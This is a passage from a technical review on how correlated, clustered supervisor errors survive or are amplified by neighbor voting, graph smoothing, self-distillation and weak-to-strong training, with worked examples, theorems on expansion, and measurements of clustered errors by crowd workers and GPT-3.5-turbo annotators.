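The same formula applies to several supervisors labeling one example. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) made ten judges from five language models by prompting each model in two ways. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, which made the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The errors of three stronger models from different companies had a correlation of 0.56. Each of these models was right about 92% of the time, and their majority vote was right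 93.3% of the time, compared with about 98% for a majority vote of three independent judges with the same accuracy.

The effective number measures how much the fraction of wrong labels varies, which is not quite the same as how often the majority is wrong. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) converts one into the other by assuming that the number of correct votes follows a bell curve. For a supervisor with a 20% error rate, 15 neighbors and a correlation of 0.3, this gives a wrong majority about 10% of the time, compared with 0.4% for independent errors. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) instead models correlated votes by having all voters copy a single draw with probability $r$ and vote independently otherwise. With $r = 0.3$, the majority would be wrong about 6.3% of the time ($0.3 \times 20\% + 0.7 \times 0.4\%$).

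The difference can be much larger than that. Consider two supervisors who each mislabel 20% of examples:

- The first mislabels 40% of examples in half of the neighborhoods and none in the rest.
- The second mislabels 60% in a fifth of the neighborhoods and 10% in the rest.

In both cases the errors of two neighbors have a correlation of 0.25. With enough neighbors, voting removes all of the first supervisor's errors, because the correct label is the most common one everywhere. For the second supervisor, 20% of the labels are wrong after voting, because every example in the bad fifth ends up wrong and every other example ends up right.

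*Odds Law* proves the general result that, as the number of voters grows, the probability of a wrong majority approaches the probability of being in a situation where each voter is wrong more than half the time. For neighbor-averaging, this limit is the share of examples in neighborhoods where the supervisor is wrong more than half the time. If the supervisor is right more often than not in every neighborhood, correlated errors only increase the number of neighbors needed for a reliable majority.

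### Smoothing as a low-pass filter

Graph smoothing has the same weakness, which we can describe in terms of signal processing. A low-pass filter keeps the slow vibrations in a sound and weakens the fast ones. On a graph, a pattern of values has a low frequency if linked examples have similar values, and a high frequency if the values change from neighbor to neighbor.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Label Efficient Semi-Supervised Learning via Graph Filtering*, show that label propagation is a low-pass filter. They measure how rough a pattern $x$ is by summing its squared differences over all links:

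$$x^\top L x = \sum_{\text{links } (i,j)} w_{ij}\,(x_i - x_j)^2, \qquad L = D - W .$$

$W$ holds the link weights and $D$ the total weight at each example. The eigenvectors of the matrix $L$ are patterns with a single frequency, and the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is that frequency. Any set of labels is a sum of such patterns. The version of label propagation that Li and colleagues analyze replaces the labels $Y$ by $(I+\beta L)^{-1}Y$, where $\beta$ sets the strength, and this multiplies each pattern by

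$$\frac{1}{1+\beta\lambda} .$$

Patterns with frequency zero pass through unchanged, and higher frequencies shrink more. The method of Zhou and colleagues has the same response if we use the Laplacian of its normalized link weights and set $\beta = \alpha/(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the neighbors' share. Zhou and colleagues use $\alpha = 0.99$, which gives $\beta = 99$, while scikit-learn's default of $\alpha = 0.2$ gives $\beta = 0.25$.

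The filter is linear, so its output is the smoothed truth plus the smoothed errors. An error pattern with a 1 at every wrong label and a 0 elsewhere has a roughness equal to the number of links between wrongly and correctly labeled examples. In the graph of six photographs, a mistake on A alone produces two such links. If all three cats have wrong labels, only the link from C to D joins a wrong label to a correct one, which is a third of a link per mistake. The true labels also change only across that link, so the error pattern is exactly as smooth as the truth, and a filter that preserves the truth must also preserve the errors.

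The effect is clearer in a larger cluster. Suppose 16 examples of one class all link to one another and to nothing else. The constant pattern then has frequency 0, and every pattern that averages zero over the cluster has frequency 16. With $\beta = 1$, smoothing keeps the cluster's average label and divides each label's deviation from it by 17.

- With one wrong label, the average probability of the true class is 0.94. Smoothing raises the wrong label from 0 to 0.88, which corrects it.
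- With ten wrong labels, the average is 0.375. Smoothing lowers the six correct labels from 1 to 0.41, so all sixteen are now wrong.
- With sixteen wrong labels, nothing changes.

Proofs that smoothing removes noise rule out the last two cases by assumption. In *Revisiting Graph Neural Networks*, NT and Maehara (2019) prove that averaging the features of linked examples closely recovers the true features if those have low frequencies and the noise is white, meaning equally strong on average at every frequency. They found that classifiers on three citation networks did best with roughly the lowest fifth of the frequencies, where added noise did relatively little damage. *Diffusion on Graph* (2025) reports a similar pattern for labels in five graph datasets. The low frequencies carried most of the information in the true labels, while the label noise was spread nearly evenly over all frequencies.

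A filter that keeps only a few low frequencies removes most white noise, but clustered errors are strongest at the same low frequencies as the truth. *Position* (2026) disputes a common derivation of the low-pass property for graph neural networks, but agrees that these networks favor low frequencies.

### When averaging does net harm

Averaging can increase the number of wrong labels. Suppose the supervisor mislabels 60% of the 3,000 examples in one region and about 2.9% of the other 7,000, for an overall error rate of 20%. Suppose also that each example's 15 neighbors share its true class and region, and that errors fall at random within each region. A vote among the neighbors then has the following effect.

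| | Bad region (3,000) | Elsewhere (7,000) | All (10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels before the vote | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Wrong labels repaired | 384 | 200 | 584 |
| Correct labels overturned | 944 | 0 | 944 |
| Wrong labels after the vote | 2,360 | 0 | 2,360 |

The majority vote among 15 neighbors is wrong 78.7% of the time in the bad region and almost never elsewhere, which raises the overall error rate from 20% to 23.6%. The vote corrects nearly every mistake outside the region, but there were only 200 of those.

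Averaging does net harm when it overturns more correct labels in majority-wrong neighborhoods than it repairs elsewhere, after allowing for the few wrong labels it happens to repair in the bad neighborhoods. As a formula, let $s_i$ be the share of the data in region $i$, $a_i$ the supervisor's error rate there, and $g_k(a_i)$ the probability that a majority of $k$ neighbors is wrong. The overall error rate changes by

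$$\sum_i s_i\,\bigl[g_k(a_i) - a_i\bigr] .$$

Each term is positive if $a_i$ is above one half and negative if it is below. With 15 neighbors, averaging reduces the share of wrong labels to about 35% in a region where 45% are wrong, but increases it to about 79% in a region where 60% are wrong.

With many neighbors, $g_k$ approaches 1 in majority-wrong regions and 0 in the others. The error rate after the vote is then the share of the data in majority-wrong regions, so the vote raises the error rate if that share exceeds the supervisor's original error rate, as in the example, where the share is 30% and the original error rate is 20%. The table below compares five supervisors who all mislabel 20% of examples but make their mistakes in different places.

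| Where the wrong labels are | Correlation between neighbors' errors | Wrong after a 15-neighbor vote | Wrong after a 51-neighbor vote | Limit with many neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% wrong everywhere | 0 | 0.4% | under 0.001% | 0% |
| 40% wrong in half the data, none elsewhere | 0.25 | 10.7% | 3.7% | 0% |
| 60% wrong in 20% of the data, 10% elsewhere | 0.25 | 15.7% | 18.5% | 20% |
| 60% wrong in 30% of the data, 2.9% elsewhere | 0.43 | 23.6% | 27.8% | 30% |
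| All wrong in 20% of the data, none elsewhere | 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The last row is the poodle annotator, where the correlation is as strong as possible and voting does no harm. Voting does the most harm when wrong labels are a narrow majority across a large region, because it then overturns the most correct labels. With two classes, wrong labels must make up more than half of a region to win its vote, so a vote among many neighbors can at most double the error rate. With more classes, a wrong label can win with less than half of the votes if it is the most common.

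In the fourth row, averaging over more neighbors also makes the damage worse, whereas it steadily reduces scattered errors. A practitioner who chose a large neighborhood because they expected scattered errors would get the worst result if the errors were clustered this way.

The calculation leaves out the boundary of the bad region, where an example has neighbors both inside and outside it. Wrong labels can spread outward there, as they did to photograph C in the earlier example, or correct labels can spread inward, depending on how many links cross the boundary (a property called expansion).

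### Repeated rounds and self-training

Most of the benefit of voting comes in the first round, but later rounds can still add errors. In the net-harm example, the first vote corrects every mistake outside the bad region and leaves about 79% of the labels inside it wrong. A second vote, if it were independent of the first, would raise that share to about 99% and bring the overall error rate close to 30%. In practice, neighboring examples share many neighbors, so the second vote is not fully independent and may change fewer labels.

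Some methods repeat the averaging without an explicit vote. In self-distillation, a developer trains a model, then trains a new copy on the first model's output probabilities, and perhaps continues for several rounds. Jeong and Chung (2024), in *Understanding Self-Distillation and Partial Label Learning in Multi-Class Classification with Label Noise*, show that this amounts to averaging labels over examples with similar embeddings. They simplify by assuming that embeddings are equally similar within every class and less similar between classes. The output of the $t$-th model for a training example is then approximately

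$$y^{(t)} = u^t\, \tilde{y} + (v^t - u^t)\,\bar{y} + (1 - v^t)\,\frac{1}{K} ,$$

where $\tilde{y}$ is the example's given label, $\bar{y}$ is the average given label in its true class, and $1/K$ stands for equal probabilities on all classes. The constants satisfy $0 < u < v < 1$, so the example's own label loses influence faster than the class average. After very many rounds, every output approaches equal probabilities and the model is useless.

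Jeong and Chung prove that the $t$-th model classifies everything correctly if, in every class, the share of correct labels exceeds the share of each wrong label by more than $1/((v/u)^t - 1)$. If $v/u$ is 2, the required lead is about 14 percentage points for the third model and about 3 for the fifth. The benefit was smaller on real data. On CIFAR-100 with 80% symmetric noise, accuracy rose from 42.7% for the first model to 45.3% for the fourth.

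The calculation assumes that each class is a single cluster. If poodles instead form a separate cluster, the same calculation averages over poodles alone. Suppose 60% of them are labeled "cat" and 40% are labeled "dog". The wrong label leads by 20 points, so with $v/u = 2$ the third model would classify every poodle as a cat, including the ones with correct labels.

Self-training adds another source of feedback, because the model's own predictions become its labels. In *Label Propagation for Deep Semi-supervised Learning*, Iscen, Tolias and colleagues (2019) start with a few labeled images and many unlabeled ones. They train a network, build a neighbor graph from its embeddings, propagate the labels over the graph, and train the network on the resulting labels, then repeat the process with a new graph. This improved accuracy on several datasets, but the given labels were correct. If a supervisor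 had labeled the poodles "cat", training on those labels could move the poodles' embeddings closer to the cats', and the next graph would then link more poodles to cats.

Self-training can go wrong even when it starts from correct labels. Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021), in *The Rich Get Richer*, studied methods that train a model to give the same answer for several altered copies of an unlabeled image, which serve as the image's neighbors. On CIFAR-10 with 250 correct labels, the model got better at recognizing automobiles, which it already recognized well, but remained poor at recognizing dogs. With 185 labels, divided unevenly among the classes, its accuracy on dogs fell during training. Zhu and colleagues explain that when a model starts out weak on a group, the altered copies can "reach consensus on a wrong label class".

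A similar loop can occur when a language model trains on its own most common answer to a question. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how rewarding a common wrong answer makes it more frequent in the next round, which increases its margin in the vote. The majority answer was wrong much more often on hard questions.

### Why smoothed errors look more confident

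Averaging also removes evidence of the errors. Before the vote, neighbors' labels in the bad region disagree about 48% of the time, which a developer could notice. After one vote, they would disagree about a third of the time even if the votes were independent, and after several rounds they may not disagree at all.

A single round of soft averaging can leave wrong labels looking uncertain. In the bad region, it typically gives the true class a probability of about 0.4. False confidence comes from steps that turn a narrow majority into a firm label, such as a hard vote, or from repeating the averaging. Iscen, Tolias and colleagues, for example, weight each propagated label by one minus its normalized entropy, a measure of how evenly its probability is spread. With two classes, a label split 60 to 40 gets a weight of 0.03 and a unanimous one gets 1. A cluster of poodles all labeled "cat" would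 therefore get full weight in training, while examples with mixed neighbors would get little.

Agreement among neighbors is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that 15 neighbors share a true class, that "cat" and "dog" are equally likely beforehand, and that the supervisor is right 80% of the time. If its errors are independent and all 15 labels are "cat", the odds in favor of "cat" are $4^{15}$ to 1, or about a billion to one. But if there is a 30% chance that all 15 labels copy a single judgment, the odds are only about 4.4 to 1, barely better than the 4 to 1 from a single label.

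Filters that rely on agreement between neighbors can fail in the same way. Bahri and colleagues discard outvoted labels instead of changing them. In the net-harm example, this method lowers the overall share of wrong labels from 20% to about 17%, so it is safer than relabeling. Within the bad region, however, it discards most correct labels and keeps most wrong ones, raising the share of wrong labels there from 60% to 85%.

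## The case that it depends on how wrong labels connect to correct ones

Researchers who hold the third view accept that supervisors make clustered errors, but they don't think averaging must preserve them. A cluster of wrong labels survives averaging only if most of the neighbors being averaged are inside the cluster. If the neighborhoods extend beyond the cluster, the correct labels around it can outweigh the wrong ones.

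### A ring of twenty photographs

Suppose twenty photographs of cats form a ring, each most similar to the two beside it. A supervisor labels sixteen of them "cat" and four "dog". Each photograph then takes the majority label in a window centered on it, so a window of 3 contains the photograph and one neighbor on each side. The table shows how many wrong labels remain after one round.

| Position of the four wrong labels | Window of 3 | Window of 5 | Window of 7 | Window of 9 |
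|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two pairs on opposite sides | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Every other photograph in a row of seven | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| One block of four | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

A window of 3 repairs all the errors if they are evenly spaced and none if they form a block. At each end of the block, the photograph's own wrong label and that of its neighbor inside the block outvote the one correct neighbor. Windows of 5 and 7 also leave the block intact, but a window of 9 repairs all of it because it always contains at least five correct labels. In general, a block of $b$ wrong labels among correct ones stays intact unless the window holds more than $2b$ labels, in which case a single round corrects the whole block.

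In the third row, a window of 3 repairs all four errors but spoils the three correct labels that lie between them.

### The price of wide windows

The wide window works here because all twenty photographs show cats. If four adjacent photographs showed dogs instead and the supervisor made no mistakes, the labels would be the same as in the last row of the table, and a window of 9 would relabel all four dogs as cats. Because the labels are identical in both cases, nobody could tell from them alone whether to use a window wide enough to relabel the block.

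Wide windows also let in votes from other classes. Suppose the ring consists of ten cats followed by ten dogs, and the supervisor labels the fourth to seventh cats "dog". A window of 3 changes nothing. A window of 9 repairs two of the four errors but overturns the correct labels of the six other cats, because their windows now include real dogs as well as mislabeled cats. This leaves eight of the ten cats with the wrong label. A useful window has to be wide compared with the supervisor's clusters of mistakes and narrow compared with the true classes.

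### Errors as a fixed function of the input

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) formalize the conditional view in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. (They are a different group from Lang, Huang and Li, who smooth labels in a single step.) Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a stronger model, the student, becomes more accurate than the weaker supervisor whose labels it trained on.

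Lang and colleagues study a supervisor that is a rule or a model, such as a rule that labels a film review positive if it contains the word "incredible". It always gives the same review the same label, so the probability of a wrong label for any particular review is either 0 or 1. They argue that the standard noise models therefore do not describe such a supervisor well.

They analyze one true class at a time and divide the examples that have weak labels into a good set, where the label is correct, and a bad set, where it is wrong. The bad set's share is $\alpha$, which must be below one half. Each example also has a neighborhood, which could be everything within a certain distance in an embedding space or, for text, every fluent paraphrase.

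Expansion measures how well the neighborhoods connect the two sets. Let $U$ be a group of correctly labeled examples and $N(U)$ all of their neighbors. The good set expands to the bad set by a factor $c$ if

$$P(N(U) \mid \text{bad}) > c\, P(U \mid \text{good})$$

for every relevant group $U$ that makes up more than a share $q$ of the good set. If $c$ is 0.8, for example, a group containing half of the good set must have neighbors in more than 40% of the bad set. The factor cannot exceed 1.

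The ring with a block of four errors shows what poor expansion looks like. With a window of 3, fourteen of the sixteen correctly labeled photographs form a group with no mislabeled neighbors. With a window of 9, eight of the sixteen have a mislabeled neighbor, and together their neighbors include all four errors.

Only the groups that the student could produce have to expand. These are sets of good examples on which some version of the student is both correct and robust. A student is robust at an example if it gives the same answer to all of the example's neighbors.

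### The correction theorem

Let $f$ be the student, $y$ the true label and $\tilde{y}$ the weak label. Within one true class, Lang and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{err}(f,y) \;\leq\; \frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\,P(f \text{ not robust}) + \mathrm{err}(f,\tilde{y}) + \alpha\left(1-\tfrac{3}{2}c\right) .$$

- $\mathrm{err}(f,y)$ is the student's true error rate.
- $P(f \text{ not robust})$ is the share of examples at which the student contradicts itself within the neighborhood. Its weight is 0.67 if the supervisor mislabels 20% of the class and 4 if it mislabels 40%.
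- $\mathrm{err}(f,\tilde{y})$ is how often the student disagrees with the supervisor. Training on the weak labels reduces this term.
- $\alpha(1-\frac{3}{2}c)$ is the supervisor's error rate with a discount for expansion. It is negative if $c$ is above two thirds.

The theorem requires $q$ to be below $\frac{3}{4}(1-2\alpha)$. It also requires that the student disagree with the supervisor, or fail to be robust, on at most a fraction $(1-\alpha+3c\alpha)/4$ of the examples.

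Suppose the supervisor mislabels 20% of a class, $c$ is 0.8, and a fully robust student disagrees with 10% of the weak labels. The student's error is then at most $0.10 + 0.20 \times (1-1.2)$, or 6%. Without expansion, the best general guarantee is the sum of the disagreement and the supervisor's error, which is 30%.

The proof starts from the correctly labeled examples on which the student is right and robust. Expansion guarantees that their neighbors include a sizable part of the bad set. The student gives those neighbors the same answer, which is right because they belong to the same true class. If the student is right and robust on 90% of the good set and $c$ is 0.8, it must be right on at least 72% of the examples that the supervisor got wrong.

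A student that copied the supervisor would make all of the supervisor's mistakes. It would also have to label many neighbors differently. With the numbers above, it would fail to be robust on more than 32% of the examples, and the theorem would no longer cover it. Correction therefore depends on the student being unable, or at least unlikely, to fit the mistakes.

Expansion compares examples of one class, so links between classes do not affect it, but they do affect robustness. A student that correctly labels a cat and a neighboring dog gives two neighbors different labels, so it is not robust at either. Widening the neighborhoods can improve expansion, but past some point it also makes a correct student less robust, a drawback similar to that of wide windows.

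A neural network is unlikely to be fully robust, because it usually gets some neighbors wrong. Lang and colleagues also prove a version for students that agree with most neighbors of most examples. This version requires that the expansion still hold without a small fraction of the links.

### The film-review experiment

Lang and colleagues tested the theorem on IMDb film reviews, half of them positive and half negative. The supervisor was a rule that labeled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appeared more often, and otherwise abstained. It labeled only 6% of the reviews. It could make a mistake when, for example, a reviewer called a bad film "an incredible burden". The student was a linear classifier on embeddings from SentenceBERT, a language model that represents whole sentences.

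Two reviews counted as neighbors if one was a paraphrase of the other. The researchers turned a mislabeled review into a correctly labeled neighbor by having a paraphrasing model remove the misleading word and then having GPT-4 add the opposite word. They used a classifier trained on true labels to check that the sentiment had not changed.

To estimate $c$, they trained five students on different subsets of the weak labels. For each student, they took the set of good reviews it got right. They divided the fraction of mislabeled reviews that had a paraphrase in this set by the fraction of good reviews that were in it. Their estimate was the smallest of the five ratios.

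| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion from correct to wrong labels | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Supervisor's error | 11% | 33% |
| Student's disagreement with the supervisor | 12% | 29% |
| Upper limit on the student's error | 5% | 37% |
| Student's error in the worst of five runs | 4% | 35% |

In the class with expansion of 0.85, the error fell from 11% to 4%. In the class with 0.50, it rose from 33% to 35%, so the upper limits distinguished the class where errors were corrected from the one where they weren't. The limits in the table come from a tighter version of the theorem. The simpler formula gives limits of 9% and 37%.

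The contrast between the classes is weaker than it looks. The 35% is from the worst run. Averaged over the five runs, accuracy on positive test reviews rose slightly, from 67.1% to 69.1%, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points. The supervisor was also wrong three times as often on positive reviews, so the classes differ in more than their expansion. The computed limits also leave out the robustness term. This probably matters little for the negative reviews, because the limit would stay below 11% unless the student was non-robust on more than about a quarter of them. For the positive reviews, each percentage point of non-robust examples would raise the simpler formula's result by about two points.

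Lang and colleagues acknowledge that their search for the worst-expanding group is a heuristic and that their experiments are limited in scope. Five students may easily miss the worst group, which would make the estimated expansion too high, but checking only one paraphrase per review misses some neighbors and makes the estimate too low. An exact check over all groups is computationally intractable.

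A second student gives clearer evidence that similarity matters. It was trained on the same weak labels but represented each review only as a collection of separate words. It reproduced the supervisor's accuracy exactly in both classes and labeled every review without a weak label negative. The SentenceBERT student reached 81.8% accuracy over all test reviews, compared with 89.4% when trained on true labels. Since both students had the same weak labels, the difference between them must come from how they represented the reviews.

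Bai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training*, measured expansion in a very different task, outlining cell nuclei in images of rat brains. Their supervisor was a general-purpose image model that got 19% of the nuclei wrong. Expansion was 0.43, and the student's error was 16%. The theorem's upper limit on the student's error was 32%, so it did not predict the improvement. The student also had advantages unrelated to neighborhoods. It received eight image channels to the supervisor's two, and it trained on artificial examples of overlapping nuclei.

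### Origins in self-training

The expansion condition comes from research on self-training, where the supervisor is an earlier model. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, treat two images as neighbors if slightly altered versions of them overlap. They assume that every small group $V$ within a class has a neighborhood at least $c$ times its own size:

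$$P_i(N(V)) \geq \min\{c\,P_i(V),\, 1\} .$$

Here $P_i$ is the distribution of examples in class $i$, and $N(V)$ includes $V$ itself. The condition applies to groups no larger than the supervisor's worst error rate in any class, which must be below one third, and $c$ must be above 3. The student minimizes a weighted sum of its disagreement with the weak labels and its inconsistency between an image and the altered versions. Its error is then at most

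$$\frac{2}{c-1}\,\mathrm{Err}(\tilde{y}) + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu ,$$

where $\mathrm{Err}(\tilde{y})$ is the supervisor's error rate and $\mu$ limits how often a small alteration changes the true class. If the supervisor mislabels 10% of every class, $c$ is 6 and $\mu$ is 0, the student mislabels at most 4%. As $c$ falls toward 3, the guaranteed improvement disappears.

Wei and colleagues explain the result through a chain of neighbors. Training makes the student consistent over short distances, and expansion turns this into consistency across a whole class. Because most of the class is labeled correctly, the correct label prevails. *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift* (2021) extends the argument to labels that pass from one part of a class to another, and notes that the distances can be measured in an embedding space.

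The theorem of Wei and colleagues sets a condition on links in the opposite direction. Roughly, any sizable group of mislabeled examples must have more correctly labeled neighbors than it has members. Lang and colleagues measured expansion in this direction as 0.17 for negative reviews, above the required 0.12, but 0.32 for positive reviews, below the required 0.49. Their own theorem requires only some expansion from correct to wrong labels, so it applies to both classes, although it guarantees no improvement for the positive reviews.

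### From a trained student to an explicit vote

Both theorems are about a trained student that treats neighbors alike. Such a student smooths the labels implicitly, and the result can differ from a vote on the same graph. On the ring of twenty cat photographs with a block of four errors, a vote among three photographs corrects none of the errors. A student that must give adjacent photographs the same answer gives all twenty the same answer. "Cat" contradicts four of the weak labels and "dog" contradicts sixteen, so the student that fits the labels best answers "cat" and corrects the whole block.

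Explicit averaging can have the same effect if repeated. If each photograph links only to the two beside it, and we use Zhou and colleagues' formula with their setting of $\alpha = 0.99$ for the neighbors' share, the wrong label's probability falls to about 0.28 in the middle of the block and lower at its ends, which corrects all four errors. With scikit-learn's default of 0.2, all four labels stay wrong.

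A single vote needs a correct majority around each example, and it can do net harm where that is missing. A group of mislabeled examples can have more correct neighbors than members and still lack those majorities. With a window of 7, the block of four mislabeled photographs has six correctly labeled neighbors, but the window around each photograph in the block contains four wrong labels and three correct ones.

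The need for links carries over from the theorems, but the numerical bounds do not. If no links lead from a cluster of errors to correct labels of the same class, as with the poodles, neither a vote nor a student that merely treats neighbors alike can be expected to correct the errors.

Which neighbors are available also differs. Wei and colleagues assume expansion for the whole population of possible examples and do not expect it to hold in a training set. In one of their examples, a bell-shaped cloud of points in $d$ dimensions expands by a factor of 1.5 when points within $1/\sqrt{d}$ of each other count as neighbors. In 1,024 dimensions that distance is about 0.03, but two sampled points are typically about 1.4 apart, so almost no point in a realistic sample would have a neighbor.

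They found the same pattern in images from a generative model. When they searched everything the model could generate, they found correctly classified images close to misclassified ones, but the nearest images in a sample of 100,000 were much farther away. A neural network can benefit from neighbors it never saw, because its answers vary smoothly between training examples. A neighbor graph has only the sampled examples, so its links may be long and may join different classes.

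Embeddings reduce this problem by drawing each class together, but some do this more than others. *Rethinking Self-Distillation* (2024) measured the similarity of CIFAR-100 images in the embeddings of a pretrained network. Similarity averaged 0.54 within a class and 0.45 between classes, with standard deviations of more than 0.1, so many pairs from different classes were more similar than many pairs from the same class. A student that implicitly averages over such embeddings also mixes classes to some extent.

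In explicit averaging, the relevant connections are the links in the graph. Pukdee and colleagues prove an error bound for label propagation that depends on the graph's local geometry and the quality of the weak labels. A developer can inspect the graph, but needs trusted labels to tell which links join a wrong label to a correct one.

### Theory that tests or bypasses expansion

Much of the later work assumes expansion. *COSMOS* (2026), a method for training personalized models across many devices, assumes both expansion and robustness. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) uses the bounds to explain why filtering out doubtful weak labels should help, since this lowers $\alpha$. It adds that the remaining examples must still resemble those removed.

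The neighborhoods themselves can also be wrong. *Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift* (2023) points out that altering an image may fail to hide a misleading feature, such as a background that often accompanies one class. Links between altered images may then join images that share that feature rather than images of the same class.

Other recent results suggest that robustness may not last through training. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) trained language models on the outputs of smaller ones, using between 8 and 512 billion tokens (word fragments). The students outperformed their supervisors only when data were limited, and with enough data they matched them. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, find something similar in a mathematical model of a small neural network. When data are abundant, the network corrects wrong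 labels early in training, and further training can undo the correction.

Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show that a student can improve on its supervisor even when both are the same kind of linear model and training runs to completion, but only if the number of weak labels falls within a certain range. Below that range the student learns too little, and above it the student inherits the supervisor's noise. These results are consistent with the theorem of Lang and colleagues, which applies only while the student is robust enough. They mean that good connections in the data cannot guarantee correction if the student has enough data, or trains long enough, to fit the supervisor's mistakes.

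A different line of theory replaces expansion with the question of which errors the student is able to represent. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds that a student can filter out a supervisor's random variation, but that anything the supervisor is structurally unable to learn puts a ceiling on the student's performance. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, derive an exact condition for linear students. They split the supervisor's error $e$ into a part $e_\parallel$ that the student can represent and a part $e_\perp$ that it cannot. With squared error and unlimited data,

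$$\text{supervisor's error} = \|e_\parallel\|^2 + \|e_\perp\|^2, \qquad \text{student's error} = A + \|e_\parallel\|^2 ,$$

where $A$ is the error the student would have even with correct labels. The student improves on the supervisor exactly when $\|e_\perp\|^2$ is greater than $A$.

This condition doesn't involve neighbors, but it often leads to the same conclusion. A student filters out errors that alternate between close neighbors, which are hard to represent, and inherits errors that cover one whole side of the embedding space, which are easy to represent. The two theories can differ on a small, isolated cluster of wrong labels. The cluster has no links to correct labels, but a simple enough student may be unable to single it out and so correct it anyway. Expansion can therefore lead to correction but isn't required for it.

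Li and Cai also prove that unlabeled data cannot always show whether the student will improve on the supervisor. They construct two situations in which the inputs, the supervisor's answers and the student's answers are identical and only the correct answers differ. The student's squared error is higher than the supervisor's in the first situation (4.25 versus 3.25) and lower in the second (8.25 versus 11.25). A developer without trusted labels could not tell which situation they were in, just as they could not tell four mislabeled cats on the ring from four real dogs.

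## Do supervisors' errors cluster among similar examples?

Crowd workers and language models both mislabel some groups of similar examples more often than others, even within a single true class, so their errors cluster to some degree. But averaging does more harm than good only if a wrong label is the most common one in enough neighborhoods, and researchers have measured this far less often than clustering.

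### Human annotators

Testing whether human mistakes cluster requires a dataset with both human labels and known correct ones. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, made two such datasets by paying workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and the 50,000 of CIFAR-100. (They are a different group from Wei, Shen and colleagues, who analyzed self-training.)

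For CIFAR-10N, three workers labeled each image independently. About 18% of the individual labels were wrong, and a majority vote reduced this to 9.0%. The researchers also made a deliberately hard version by choosing a wrong label whenever at least one worker had given one, which made 40.2% of the labels wrong. For CIFAR-100N, each image had one worker, who chose one of 20 broad groups and then one of the 100 classes. The class was wrong for 40.2% of images and the broad group for 25.6%.

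Wei and colleagues tested whether workers' mistakes depended on an image's content. They took embeddings from a network trained on the correct labels, used k-means to divide each true class into five clusters, and counted how often workers gave each label within each cluster. The mix of labels clearly differed between clusters of the same class. If the noise depended only on the class, all five clusters of deer, for example, would have had the same mix, apart from chance.

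They checked this against synthetic labels with the same overall transition matrix. Let $p_{i,\nu}$ be the list of label frequencies in cluster $\nu$ of class $i$. The test compares two distances:

$$d^{(1)}_{i,\nu} = \| p^{\text{human}}_{i,\nu} - p^{\text{synthetic}}_{i,\nu} \|^2, \qquad d^{(2)}_{i,\nu} = \| p^{\text{synthetic}}_{i,\nu} - p^{\text{synthetic}\,\prime}_{i,\nu} \|^2 .$$

The prime marks the same synthetic noise with clusters recalculated from randomly altered copies of the images, so $d^{(2)}$ measures how much the frequencies vary by chance. Over ten repetitions, the two sets of distances differed ($p = 1.8 \times 10^{-36}$). CIFAR-100N gave a similar result.

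A tiny p-value shows that the variation is real, but not that it is large. With about 1,000 images in an average cluster, the test can detect small differences, and the ten repetitions are not independent evidence because they reuse the same human labels. Neighborhoods where most labels are wrong also seem to be rare in CIFAR-10, since the weighted vote of Di Salvo and colleagues reached 97.2% accuracy even though about 40% of the human labels were wrong.

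In CIFAR-100N, the most common label was wrong for pine trees, shrews and streetcars. A vote among many neighbors of the same class would therefore tend to give the whole class the wrong label, even if the mistakes were scattered within it. Some of the mistakes are debatable. When a photograph showed a man holding a flatfish, the official label was usually "flatfish", but workers tended to choose "man". Such photographs probably resemble one another, so these labels are likely to cluster.

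### Language models as annotators

Thapaliya, Huang and Zhang (2026) made a more direct measurement in *Where LLM Annotators Fail*. They had GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, classify texts from five graphs, four of research papers (CiteSeer, Cora, PubMed and DBLP) and one of Wikipedia articles (WikiCS). They embedded the texts with an encoder trained without labels, then used k-means to divide each dataset into twice as many clusters as it had classes. Finally, they calculated GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy for every combination of cluster and true class with at least 20 examples.

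The model labeled 64.7% of DBLP's "Database" class correctly, but its accuracy ranged from 81.0% in the best cluster to 21.6% in the worst. DBLP has four classes, so even if the wrong labels in the worst cluster were split evenly among the other three, each would have 26.1%, more than the correct label. A vote among enough neighbors from that class and cluster would therefore give the wrong label, even though most labels in the class as a whole are right.

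Thapaliya and colleagues used an F-statistic to compare the differences in accuracy between clusters with the differences that chance would produce. The statistic should be close to 1 if the errors depend only on the true class.

| Dataset | Accuracy, averaged over classes | Gap between best and worst cluster of a class | F-statistic | Clusters where the most common label is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
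| CiteSeer | 65% | 71 points | 25.8 | 3 of 12 |
| Cora | 59% | 55 points | 14.8 | 3 of 14 |
| PubMed | 76% | 14 points | 25.7 | 1 of 6 |
| WikiCS | 68% | 65 points | 34.2 | 3 of 20 |
| DBLP | 71% | 62 points | 125.3 | 1 of 8 |

They also ran the procedure on a control dataset, where they had replaced the true labels with random draws that depended only on the class and were right 62% of the time. The F-statistic was 1.1 (p = 0.19), so the procedure didn't find clusters of errors where there were none.

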